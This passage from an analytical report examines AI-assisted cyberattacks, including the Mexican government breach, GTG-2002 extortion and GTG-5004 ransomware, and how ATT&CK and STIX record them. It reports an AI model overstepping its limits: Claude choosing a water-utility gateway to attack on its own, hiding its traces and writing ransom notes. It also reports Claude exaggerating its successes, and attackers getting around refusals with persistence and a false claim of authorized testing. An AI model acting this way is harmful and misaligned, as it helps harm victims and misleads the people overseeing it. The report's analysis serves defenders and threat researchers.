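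Guru and colleagues also conclude that skill is a weak predictor of uplift, meaning what an attacker gains from AI. But ARiES does not measure uplift, because none of its three components includes an estimate of what the same attacker could have done without a model. A state agency could score close to 100 for an operation that its own staff would have managed without AI, while a beginner who produced working malware for the first time might score 50 despite gaining far more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later defined uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, judged by speed, scale and depth.

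### What earned GTG-1002 its 100

The scoring rules make it hard to accept Guru and colleagues' view that GTG-1002 got its maximum score because of how it chained techniques together. The three maximums add up to exactly 100, so the group must have received full or nearly full marks for everything. That includes intent, skill and damage, on which a team of people typing every command could also have scored highly. The part of the score closest to orchestration covers the attacker's choice of product, but it rewards the potential to automate, even if the attacker automates nothing. About 80 percent of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code.

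Orchestration may still be what made GTG-1002 so dangerous, but the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's description of the campaign, and the score adds little to it.

A similar problem affects lateral movement, the technique that best predicted a high risk score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. But an attacker who moves through a network has a victim, which should raise Impact. The work takes expertise, which should raise the skill grade, and a model that helps with it contributes to serious harm, which should raise Vulnerability. Together, these effects could easily account for the 9.6-point difference. The analysts removed skill from the score before comparing skill with the score, but they report no such correction for lateral movement. Comparing lateral movement with something outside the score, such as confirmed data theft, would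 be a better test.

Some of these comparisons also involve very few accounts. The article lists remote services (T1021) among the techniques that were three to five times as common in the highest-risk group as in the whole population, but fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used Claude for remote services. The article does not give the size of the highest-risk group, but Verizon reports that less than 1 percent of the accounts in its version of the data were high or critical risk, which is seven accounts at most. If the comparison used those tiers, one or two accounts could change the ratios considerably.

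Lateral movement is still a useful warning sign, because an intruder who is already moving between machines is a more urgent problem for a defender than one who is still writing malware. That was equally true before attackers had AI, and defenders can recognize it without ARiES.

### The rise from 33.5 to 56.1 percent

The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Very few accounts were above medium, so nearly all of the increase must be a shift from low to medium.

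The size of the change in behavior behind this rise depends on how many accounts scored close to the cutoff. The article doesn't publish the spread of scores, but if they formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average gain of only about 6 points out of 100 would produce the whole rise.

The score could have risen 6 points without any change in what attackers were trying to do. Guru and colleagues grant that better detection may have contributed. Investigators who can see more of an account's activity will find more evidence of intent and harm, and both count towards the score. Newer models could also have raised it, because ARiES gives points for the model's capacity to help. In that case, attackers making the same requests would have become more dangerous because Anthropic had released more capable models.

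Anthropic cites the shift towards account discovery and exfiltration as evidence of a real change in behavior. It also says that the growth in accounts at medium risk or above was concentrated among attackers who used AI for lateral movement, credential theft and web shells (programs that let an intruder control a web server). This second claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement in the whole year, while a rise of 22.6 percentage points would mean roughly 90 additional accounts at medium risk or above if the two halves of the year had equal numbers of accounts. Credential theft and web shells might account for the difference, but the article gives no counts for them by period.

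The claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing has even less support in the published figures. Verizon's version of the data has 793 accounts from 11 months, or about 72 a month, and the final version adds 39 from one more month. I would not read this as a decline, since Anthropic may not have finished processing the latest bans. The accounts were also chosen for their detail, so they can't show whether the number of attackers is rising or falling.

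### The same accounts in Verizon's breach report

Verizon's analysts had long been skeptical that AI would make a measurable difference to real break-ins. They used Anthropic's data to examine whether attackers used AI for unusual techniques or familiar ones. For each technique in the data, they counted the malware and other attack tools that ATT&CK lists as using it. The median was 55. Less than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one listed example or none, such as tampering with the firmware that runs before a computer's operating system loads.

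Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect. On this view, defenders need to keep pace with faster attacks but don't need to reinvent their defenses. Verizon acknowledges that Anthropic's data contains only techniques in ATT&CK, so the analysis can identify rare techniques but not new ones. The measure also doesn't capture quality. If Claude wrote a version of a common technique that existing security tools missed, it would still count as a familiar case.

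Verizon could also compare attackers' requests to Claude with what happened to victims, which is not possible with Anthropic's data alone. Among the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, phishing made up 44 percent and exploiting vulnerabilities 32 percent. In Verizon's records, the share of break-ins that began with phishing has barely changed for several years. The report suggests that AI may help inexperienced groups write better English without making organizations much more likely to fall for their emails. But exploitation of vulnerabilities appeared in 32 percent of breaches, up from 18 percent in the previous edition.

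The comparison can't establish that AI caused that increase. Successful phishing may also have increased even though its share stayed flat, if other kinds of break-in grew just as fast. The periods also overlap only partly. The incidents in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) date from October 2024 to November 2025, according to its executive summary, so they miss most of the second half of Anthropic's year, when the risk scores were higher.

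The two companies' conclusions are mostly compatible. Verizon writes that 99 percent of the attackers were low or medium risk, and Anthropic writes that more than half were medium or higher by the end. Both can be true of the same accounts because both figures include medium-risk attackers. Verizon also agrees that in the more novel cases, attackers chain stages together or let an agent make decisions about targets. It finds the individual steps familiar, while Anthropic criticizes how ATT&CK handles the connections between them.

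### The view from one provider

Anthropic can study only people who use its models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers do. Cardiet and colleagues expect more attackers to move to models they run themselves as the large providers' safeguards improve. If they are right, a later study of banned accounts could show attackers becoming less skilled simply because the skilled ones had left.

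Anthropic's reports on individual operations do not fill this gap, because Anthropic selects unusual cases for them. In its September 2026 report, AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations described, and the way of working seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anthropic says these were its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. The 832 accounts are a broader group, and in most of them the attacker wanted help writing malware.

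Anthropic and the victim see different parts of an attack. When someone has Claude write malware on their own computer, nothing appears in the logs of the company they later attack, and Anthropic may have no record of the logins and file transfers that the company can see. Because defenders can't see this preparation, Cardiet and colleagues, who work for the security company Vectra, argue that they should watch for suspicious behavior inside their networks. Vectra sells this kind of monitoring, and the paper's list of techniques that defenders supposedly can't observe includes disabling security tools and injecting code into other programs, which normally happen on the victim's machines. The paper is right about malware development, though, which is the most common use of Claude in the study and would almost never appear in a defender's own mapping.

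## The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican government agencies and copy their data. The attacker left files from the operation, including long conversations with Claude, where outsiders could read them. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the files while hunting for traces of active attacks and published its findings in February and April 2026.

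These files let researchers count what the person typed and what the model did in response, while for GTG-1002 the public has only Anthropic's estimate. Other companies could also check parts of Gambit's account. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* reports that the security company found one of the attacker's control servers and read the conversations exposed on it. Trend Micro later used technical traces from Gambit's report to confirm that both companies were tracking the same actor. Outsiders had no such traces for GTG-1002.

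### Nine agencies or ten

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), one of the first news reports, states that the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data. This included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials. Gambit named the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility among the victims. SOCRadar, another security company, reports that health information and details about victims of domestic violence were also exposed.

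Sources differ on the number of victims. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports ten government agencies plus a financial institution. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026) includes the financial institution in its count of at least ten agencies. Accounts published after Gambit's technical report in April give nine agencies. Gambit may have dropped a victim it could not confirm, or counted only government bodies in that report.

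Sources also disagree about who carried out the breach and why. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator with a financial motive, and Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* also describes a lone hacker. But Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the breach to a small group. The financial motive is uncertain because Gambit said in February that it did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

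The 195 million records can't each belong to a different living resident, because Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants. Some are probably duplicates, or belong to companies or people who have died.

Some of the named victims deny that they were breached. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected, according to Claims Journal. SC Media reports that the tax authority also dismissed the breach. Gambit had a reason to want attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the day it published. But Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, and Trend Micro read some of the conversations itself. There is therefore strong evidence of what the attacker and the models did, but weaker evidence of what data was taken from each agency, particularly where it rests on a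 model's own notes, because Claude had exaggerated its successes in the GTG-1002 campaign.

### The person, Claude Code and GPT-4.1

The attacker started with the tax authority and gave Claude instructions in Spanish. Claude refused some requests, at the start and later, but the attacker eventually got past its safeguards. Claude Code then did most of the technical work. It wrote scripts to exploit flaws in public-facing servers, set up tunnels (relayed connections that let it reach machines inside a network), scanned for further targets, collected keys and passwords, and copied databases. Gambit found evidence that the attacker had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities.

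Trend Micro reports that the attacker organized this work with a folder for each victim, where Claude recorded what it had done and found. A later session could read the notes and continue unfinished tasks. GTG-1002 used Claude's notes for the same purpose, and MITRE classified those notes under Generate Content.

The attacker mostly used GPT-4.1 to turn data from compromised servers into structured reports in Spanish. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, told Claims Journal that there were thousands of these reports, which identified the internal systems to attack next and the credentials to use. According to Check Point Research, the reports then supplied the tasks for new Claude sessions.

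OpenAI gave a different account, saying it had identified attempts to use its models in ways that broke its rules and that the models had refused. But Gambit says the attacker also got advice from ChatGPT on moving through networks and on the chance of being detected. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI's models refused explicit requests for help with an attack but still summarized data without detecting its origin.

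### Five commands per prompt

Check Point Research reports that the recovered record contains 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI executed, across 34 sessions. That is about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. The attack averaged roughly 22 prompts a day over the seven weeks or so from late December to mid-February.

If each prompt and each command counts as one action, Claude performed 83 percent of the actions. This is within the 80 to 90 percent range that Anthropic estimated for GTG-1002. But in Mexico the person gave a new instruction for every five commands on average, while GTG-1002's operators let Claude work for hours between reviews. So attacks with similar percentages can involve very different amounts of supervision.

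The ratio of commands to prompts is a better measure, but still rough. An average of five commands per prompt could mean that nearly every prompt led to five, or that hundreds led to one each and a few led to long runs. Prompts also differ in how much they leave the model to decide. One might be a detailed plan, and another might be only an instruction to continue. When the person relayed a task that GPT-4.1 had proposed, the record would show a human prompt even though a model had chosen the task.

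To judge autonomy properly, someone would have to read the conversations and mark whether the attacker or the AI first proposed each consequential step. Those who hold the files from this breach could do this.

Trend Micro's analysts did read conversations, and concluded that the attacker "didn't fully delegate operations to the AI agent". The attacker used Claude as an assistant, watched its work, and interrupted to correct it when it went in the wrong direction. The intrusions that Trend Micro dated using these conversations took place between December 27 and January 4, so the attacker may have supervised Claude less closely later. Even with this supervision, the attacker got into six government bodies in those nine days.

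Check Point Research found that Claude sometimes took steps that the attacker had not specifically requested. For example, after gaining full control of a civil registry server, it copied the system's password hash file and altered timestamps to hide its traces. These steps were consistent with general instructions that the attacker had supplied earlier. Claude chose when to apply them, which is a limited form of autonomy.

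### The water utility

The clearest case of a model choosing a target comes from the intrusion into the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, which specializes in securing industrial systems, to help investigate. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information across it. Claude found a server running a vNode gateway, a product that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems or given it any background on them. It recognized the gateway as a possible route to the equipment that runs the water supply, and rated it a strategically significant target. Dragos says this happened within hours of the break-in,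 and that people mapping a network by hand normally take considerably longer.

Claude then found that a single password protected the gateway's web page. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and used them in a large automated attempt to log in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them. A person with the same access but without AI might have overlooked the server. Jay Deen, the Dragos analyst who wrote the account, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment" and began working out plausible ways in.

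While carrying out a broad order to survey the utility's network, Claude picked one server, explained why it mattered and worked out how to attack it. As far as Dragos' account shows, Claude didn't choose the utility itself, and Dragos doesn't say in its summary whether the attacker approved the login attempt before Claude started it. GPT-4.1's reports and Claude's advice also influenced the choice of targets elsewhere in the campaign. Simpson said the attacker asked Claude which other government systems might hold employees' identities, which suggests that some of the later break-ins were opportunistic.

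Dragos rejects the idea that autonomous AI is now compromising infrastructure. It says current models do not give attackers new abilities against industrial systems, and that the attack methods in this case were well documented. Gambit calls the breach "AI-assisted" in the title of its report. The term seems right for the campaign as a whole, because a person started it, gave over a thousand instructions and stepped in when Claude went astray. But the term would fit the Vietnamese campaign just as well, even though people apparently carried out that attack themselves. In Mexico, Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks and found a target its operator had not thought of. A single label for the whole campaign can't convey this difference, because human control varied from step to step.

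### Where the choice of target would go

ATT&CK's part for industrial control systems is separate from the one for office networks and has its own 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques, as well as entries for 18 kinds of equipment, which MITRE calls assets. The gateway in Monterrey connected the two kinds of network, so it is a good test of where an analyst would record Claude's decision. One plausible mapping of the intrusion looks like this:

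| Step | Who did it | Closest entry in ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the office network | Claude, on the person's order | Network Service Discovery (T1046) and Remote System Discovery (T1018) |
| Recognize one server as a route to the industrial systems | Claude | None |
| Pick its login page as the best way in | Claude | None |
| Read the manufacturer's documentation | Claude | No good fit, since Reconnaissance covers research before a break-in |
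| Try a list of likely passwords | Claude | Password Guessing (T1110.001) |
| Enter the industrial network | Nobody, as far as Dragos could tell | Industrial part of ATT&CK |

Dragos calls the login attempt a password spray. In ATT&CK, spraying means trying a few passwords on many accounts (T1110.003). The gateway's page had only one password to guess, so the neighboring sub-technique fits better.

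The entries for the office network cover the search and the password guessing. The industrial entries would cover anything the attacker did beyond the gateway, but the attacker apparently did nothing there. Listing the gateway as an industrial asset could show what kind of machine Claude attacked, but not how it became a target. Claude's judgment could be recorded only in free text, either in the campaign's summary or in the note beside the password guessing.

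ATT&CK would treat a human attacker's choice the same way, so the gap is not new. It used to matter less because an attack on an industrial gateway was fairly good evidence that the intruder knew about industrial systems and had come for them. An analyst who drew that conclusion in Monterrey would have been wrong on both counts and might have spent time looking for a specialized group. For a utility, this means any intruder in its office network may now find the gateway, including one who came to steal customer records.

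### Trend Micro's mapping and MITRE's entry

Trend Micro published a list of ATT&CK techniques for this attacker. Its 27 rows cover 13 of the 14 tactics in older versions of ATT&CK, all but Impact, which is about the same breadth as Anthropic's mapping of GTG-1002. By this measure, an attacker who was apparently one person looks much like a state-sponsored team. That may be a fair picture of what the person achieved with AI, but it is little evidence of the skill of the person, who left the record of the whole operation on an exposed server. The list also would not distinguish this attacker from others in the region, since Trend Micro and Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, have described other AI-assisted intrusions in Latin America that used similar tools.

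One of the 27 rows in Trend Micro's table, T1588.007, mentions AI, and it covers obtaining access to AI. The table has no free text to explain what Claude did.

The list also omits some actions that Trend Micro describes in the same article. The attacker installed web shells, had Claude plant an SSH key so they could log in again later, and used a backdoor program that Trend Micro thinks AI helped to write. ATT&CK has entries for all of these (T1505.003, T1098.004 and T1587.001). The list includes Exploitation for Client Execution (T1203), which covers flaws in programs such as browsers and office software, but the article describes attacks on servers. These are ordinary mapping errors that a second analyst could have corrected without changing ATT&CK.

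The mapping does not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Trend Micro found that in some cases the attacker got no further because Claude could not find a way to move through a well-configured network. The two rows for lateral movement omit this, although defenders would probably like to know what stopped the attack.

The IDs also don't capture how Claude's scripts differed from ordinary tools. Claude wrote many of them on the spot, and they changed from one use to the next. Trend Micro points out that security products that look for known tools are less likely to catch such scripts. The mapping puts them all under Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), where a well-known hacking script would also go. Nor do the IDs record how quickly Claude developed its tools. The central program in the Monterrey intrusion had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and Claude kept revising it as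 parts failed. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from basic to fully working in two days, according to Dragos.

MITRE added a campaign entry for the breach in version 20. In the release notes, MITRE calls it "an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure", the same description Gambit used. MITRE refers to unidentified attackers, including these, as "threat actors" in the text beside each technique.

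That wording makes it hard to describe the division of labor. If MITRE's curators described Monterrey in the style of the GTG-1002 entry, they would write that the threat actors used Claude to find an industrial gateway. That would be accurate, but readers would naturally assume that the threat actors had been looking for one. The curators could avoid this by adding that Claude identified the gateway unprompted, but someone who searched ATT&CK by technique would still not learn that.

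A reader interested in water utilities could miss this case if ATT&CK lists it only in the office part. Some campaigns appear in more than one part, since MITRE counts 57 in the office part, 3 in the part for phones and 10 in the industrial part, but only 61 in total. This one could in principle appear in both the office and industrial parts, but Claude's failed login attempt took place on the office network, so there may be no industrial technique to list.

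The campaign's list of techniques also doesn't show that the attacker sent 1,088 prompts and interrupted Claude when it went wrong, or that a second company's model proposed many of the next steps. The number of prompts and the attacker's corrections were public months before ATT&CK version 20 came out, but ATT&CK has no standard field for either.

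## Extortion and ransomware by low-skilled criminals

Trend Micro's list of techniques for the Mexican breach doesn't show how skilled the attacker was. Two criminal cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report, which also covers the Vietnamese campaign, make this gap easier to see. In one, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from many organizations and demand money to keep it secret. In the other, someone who apparently could not write ransomware sold it to other criminals.

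### An extortionist with at least 17 targets

The extortionist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, hit at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied sensitive data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting files and charging for the key as ransomware gangs usually do. Demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

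The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that contained preferred methods of attack and falsely claimed the work was authorized security testing. Claude scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the machines through which employees connect to an office network from outside, and sorted the results by country and technology. During the break-ins, it found the most important servers, extracted passwords and advised on how to get further into the networks. It also rewrote a tunneling tool so that Windows' built-in antivirus would miss it. The stolen data included patient records, bank details and a defense contractor's export-controlled documents.

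Claude then read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote each victim a separate ransom note. The notes cited the victim's finances and number of employees, threatened trouble with industry regulators, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from the data, such as extorting the organization, selling the data to other criminals, or extorting the people named in it.

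Anthropic gives no technique IDs for this case. One plausible mapping of the main steps is:

| Step | Tactic | Closest technique |
|---|---|---|
| Scan VPN endpoints for weaknesses | Reconnaissance | Vulnerability Scanning (T1595.002) |
| Find the servers that hold accounts and databases | Discovery | Remote System Discovery (T1018) |
| Extract passwords | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping (T1003) |
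| Disguise malicious programs as Microsoft software | Stealth | Masquerading (T1036) |
| Copy the data out | Exfiltration | Unclear, because Anthropic doesn't name the channel |
| Decide how much to demand | None | None |
| Write the ransom note | Resource Development | Generate Content (T1683) |
| Show the note when a victim's computer starts | Impact | Internal Defacement (T1491.001) |
| Demand the money | Impact | Financial Theft (T1657) |

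MITRE's T1657 covers the demand but not how the amount was calculated, so a criminal who demanded $100,000 from every victim would get the same ID. This is reasonable by MITRE's own rules, because Claude calculated the amount from copies of the data, where the victim could not detect it, and human gangs also base their demands on what a victim can pay. But a person needs time to read a stranger's financial records, which limits how many victims one criminal can handle. Having Claude read them removes most of that limit.

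Generate Content is a weak match for drafting the notes. MITRE treats it as preparation for an operation, but Claude wrote these notes after the theft, using the stolen data. The same ID also covers notes that a person writes.

It isn't clear that this criminal was unskilled. Anthropic's simulated version of the instruction file lists several attacks on Windows' login system and includes a seven-step checklist for each new network. Writing that without help would require a fair amount of knowledge about intrusions, although the criminal could have copied it. Anthropic claims that one person would have found these attacks harder and slower by hand, which is as much about labor as about skill.

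### Ransomware from someone who apparently could not write it

The ransomware seller, GTG-5004, was based in the UK and had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware alone cost $400. For $800, buyers also got a web console for managing victims, along with tools for controlling infected machines. A program for hiding other malware from antivirus software cost $1,200.

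According to Anthropic, the seller seemed unable to implement encryption, get around security software or fix problems without Claude. As the seller kept prompting, Claude first wrote basic encryption and evasion, then features to hinder analysis and file recovery, and finally better ways to deliver and control the malware. Anthropic calls the result capable but names no victims.

| What the ransomware does | Closest technique |
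|---|---|
| Encrypts files | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) |
| Deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps | Inhibit System Recovery (T1490) |
| Looks for shared folders on the network | Network Share Discovery (T1135) |
| Loads itself into legitimate processes | Dynamic-link Library Injection (T1055.001) |
| Calls the operating system directly, bypassing security monitoring | Native API (T1106) |
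| Checks whether an analyst is examining it | Debugger Evasion (T1622) |

An analyst assigns these IDs based on what the program does, so ransomware with the same features written by an expert would get the same six IDs. The August 2025 report also describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and used Claude to write malware for stealing data. Like the seller's ransomware, that malware called the operating system directly, injected itself into other processes and checked for analysts. It would share T1106 and T1622 with the ransomware and get a different sub-technique of T1055. The remaining differences in the IDs come from the malware's purpose, not from how much each developer knew.

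Few ATT&CK techniques would cover the seller's actions. Writing the ransomware falls under Develop Capabilities: Malware (T1587.001), and getting access to Claude falls under Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007). Selling the ransomware has no obvious entry, since Resource Development covers what attackers acquire or build for their own operations. A customer's purchase of the kit would fall under Obtain Capabilities: Malware (T1588.001).

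Whether an attacker made malware or bought it used to be evidence of their skill. An attacker assigned T1587.001 (developing malware) could probably program, or employed someone who could. That inference is now much weaker, because T1587.001 also applies to the low-skilled seller.

### Why ATT&CK leaves out skill

ATT&CK describes attackers' actions and leaves out their skill. A hospital has to detect the encryption of its files whether a beginner or an expert wrote the program, and a difference in skill alone would not meet MITRE's criteria for a new technique. Analysts can observe a deleted backup directly, but they have to infer skill, often from thin evidence. Leaving skill out may not make it much harder for defenders to decide what to deal with first, since skill correlated only weakly with risk among Anthropic's 832 banned accounts.

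The loss is greater for attribution. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. One of its examples is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 political organizations, media outlets and related bodies and broke into at least 14 of them. With Claude's help, this person exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level activist into an advanced threat. But the campaign can't show what this person could have done without AI, and an able programmer might have left much the same traces.

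Analysts can record an attacker's skill in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about attacks. The standards body OASIS (2025) maintains STIX, and its records of threat actors can include a rating of sophistication on a seven-level scale. MITRE publishes ATT&CK in STIX, but it records groups as "intrusion sets", a type of record that doesn't use this scale.

### Rating the ransomware seller

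| STIX level | Definition in brief | Does it fit the seller? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Runs tools without understanding them | Partly, but the seller also produced a tool |
| Minimal | Uses well-known tools and relies on others to develop them | Yes, if Claude counts as "others" |
| Intermediate | Uses attack toolkits proficiently and plans attacks | No evidence |
| Advanced | Creates tools and has a background in software development | The product fits, the person doesn't |
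| Expert | Creates tools from scratch and attacks unknown vulnerabilities | The product fits in part, the person doesn't |
| Innovator | Works in a well-funded team that discovers new vulnerabilities | No |
| Strategic | State actor able to tamper with products before they reach customers | No |

The OASIS scale assumes that people who can produce a tool also understand it. It lists "Malware Creator" as an example of an expert, and the seller created malware. But it also requires experts to know security systems, defenses and attack methods thoroughly, and by Anthropic's account the seller could not get an encryption routine to work without help.

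The most sensible rating for the person selling the ransomware is "minimal". OASIS describes the scale as a measure of the threat actor's skill, and an AI that writes the code does what other programmers do for a "minimal" attacker. STIX can also give the seller the role "malware-author" and describe the ransomware in a separate record linked to its author. The result accurately describes a "minimal" malware author, a combination that would have looked like a mistake before AI.

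STIX, the OASIS standard for sharing threat intelligence, separates an attacker's skill from their resources because a barely skilled attacker might have a crime ring's resources. Access to Claude could also count as a resource. But the STIX resource scale measures the size of the organization, from an individual to a government, so a lone ransomware seller with a coding agent would still get the lowest rating.

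The more useful rating depends on what the reader wants to predict. A company that might face the ransomware should use the rating of the product. Anthropic, having banned the seller's account, would want to know whether the seller could carry on without Claude, so the rating of the person would be more useful to it. Anthropic could also judge the person from the prompts, but a victim who found the ransomware would see only competent code and might well choose "advanced".

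AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) assesses another attacker without assigning one overall rating. The attacker, a Russian-speaking individual or small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. It used exposed login pages and weak passwords, not a flaw in the firewalls. It then stole complete sets of account credentials from several organizations and targeted those organizations' backup servers, which often precedes ransomware.

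AWS rates this attacker's skill as low to medium, dependence on AI as extensive, scale as broad, depth inside victims' networks as shallow and operational security as inadequate. The attacker used many custom scripts, which would suggest a rating of "advanced" on the STIX scale, but AI wrote them, and the attacker could not debug a failed exploit and gave up on well-defended targets. A defender can infer from AWS's separate ratings that basic precautions would probably have stopped this attacker. A single STIX rating of "minimal" or "advanced" would not show this.

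### More attackers, better attackers or faster attackers

The claim that AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime can mean several things, and each needs different evidence:

- **More people can attack.** This needs people who fail at a whole attack without AI and succeed with it, or a count of newcomers among real attackers.
- **The same people attack better.** This needs people of equal experience, some with AI and some without, and a measure of how far they get.
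- **The same people attack faster.** This needs timings for work that people can finish either way.

Single cases are poor evidence for any of these because nobody knows what the same criminal would have done without AI. Controlled studies can provide that comparison. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial for the UK's AI Security Institute. The trial gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges that included three complete attacks. Half could use AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

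AI made little statistically significant difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting than with finishing. The models' safeguards also hindered participants, and half of those with AI had at least one request refused.

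That result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that required no knowledge of security. The researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what almost no participant in the trial managed.

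The second study measured the agent's performance without novices, so their success with it has to be inferred. That inference seems sound for attacks on unpatched systems with known flaws, because the person has little left to get wrong. It is weaker for a whole crime, because the test systems had no defenders and a real extortionist must also choose victims, collect the money and avoid arrest.

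The best evidence that AI improves a given person's performance comes from professional-style security testing. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by experience and gave each of them eight hours to attack an identical test network. One person in each pair could use Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those with AI scored an average of 66 for the weaknesses they found, against 27 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

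All 40 participants got into the outermost part of the network, so AI did not turn people who couldn't attack at all into attackers. The same AI working alone scored 76 but never reached the internal network, which suggests that people still contributed something on a harder target. The highest score, 158, went to a person without AI. The fixed time limit also makes it hard to tell whether AI made people better at attacking or only faster, since some of those without AI might have got as far in a week.

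It is less clear who benefits most. The trial's figures suggest that novices do, but a contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. One possible explanation is that an agent can help a beginner complete an easy attack, but harder attacks require someone to notice when the agent has made a mistake.

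The controlled evidence that AI makes people faster is weak. Novices in the trial who finished a challenge took less than half as long with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but Aguirre and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped weaker novices finish, their slower times would have made the gain in speed look smaller.

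Real attacks using AI have been fast, but these cases include no comparison with attacks made without it. Anthropic describes extortionists it suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of them went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic calls several of these attackers advanced, so their speed is weak evidence of what beginners can do.

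### The ransomware kits that came before AI

Low-skilled criminals could buy technical help long before AI models could provide it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how the makers of hard-to-use criminal tools started selling help with them, and then whole services that required little technical knowledge. They argue that AI has so far changed this market very little, with the main exceptions being bulk activities such as social media bots and some romance scams. Drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, they found that skilled users saved time with AI, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. One forum user explained that people who don't know how code works can't tell which part of it broke.

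Beginners could already buy ransomware kits, which is a good reply to the claim that AI has suddenly let unskilled people use ransomware. A customer of GTG-5004 could buy a kit for $400 without using Claude. But AI seems to have let the seller, also a beginner, produce the ransomware. More sellers could mean lower prices and more variants for antivirus companies to keep up with, even if the number of people able to launch an attack stayed the same.

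A ransomware kit encrypts files, but someone still has to get into the network and find out what is valuable there. Criminals can buy that access too, but GTG-2002 used a single AI agent to adapt to each network, read the files and write the threats.

A fair test of this reply would compare beginners with AI to beginners with a commercial kit. Yu and colleagues came closest, because everyone in their study used Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many standard attack tools. AI therefore gave participants an advantage beyond what ready-made tools provided, but the study didn't test whether it would add anything to a criminal service with customer support.

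The forum evidence may also be dated. The posts that Hughes and colleagues quote run to the end of 2025, before the release of the agents that solved all the trial's challenges. The researchers acknowledge that people with working methods have a reason to keep quiet, but expect that real gains would still have shown up in boasts and advertisements. AI's role is less likely to show up that way for a product like GTG-5004's. Unless the seller mentioned Claude, the ransomware would have looked like any other kit on the forum, and a beginner who bought it would have seemed to prefer a ready-made tool to AI.

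## Malware that calls a language model

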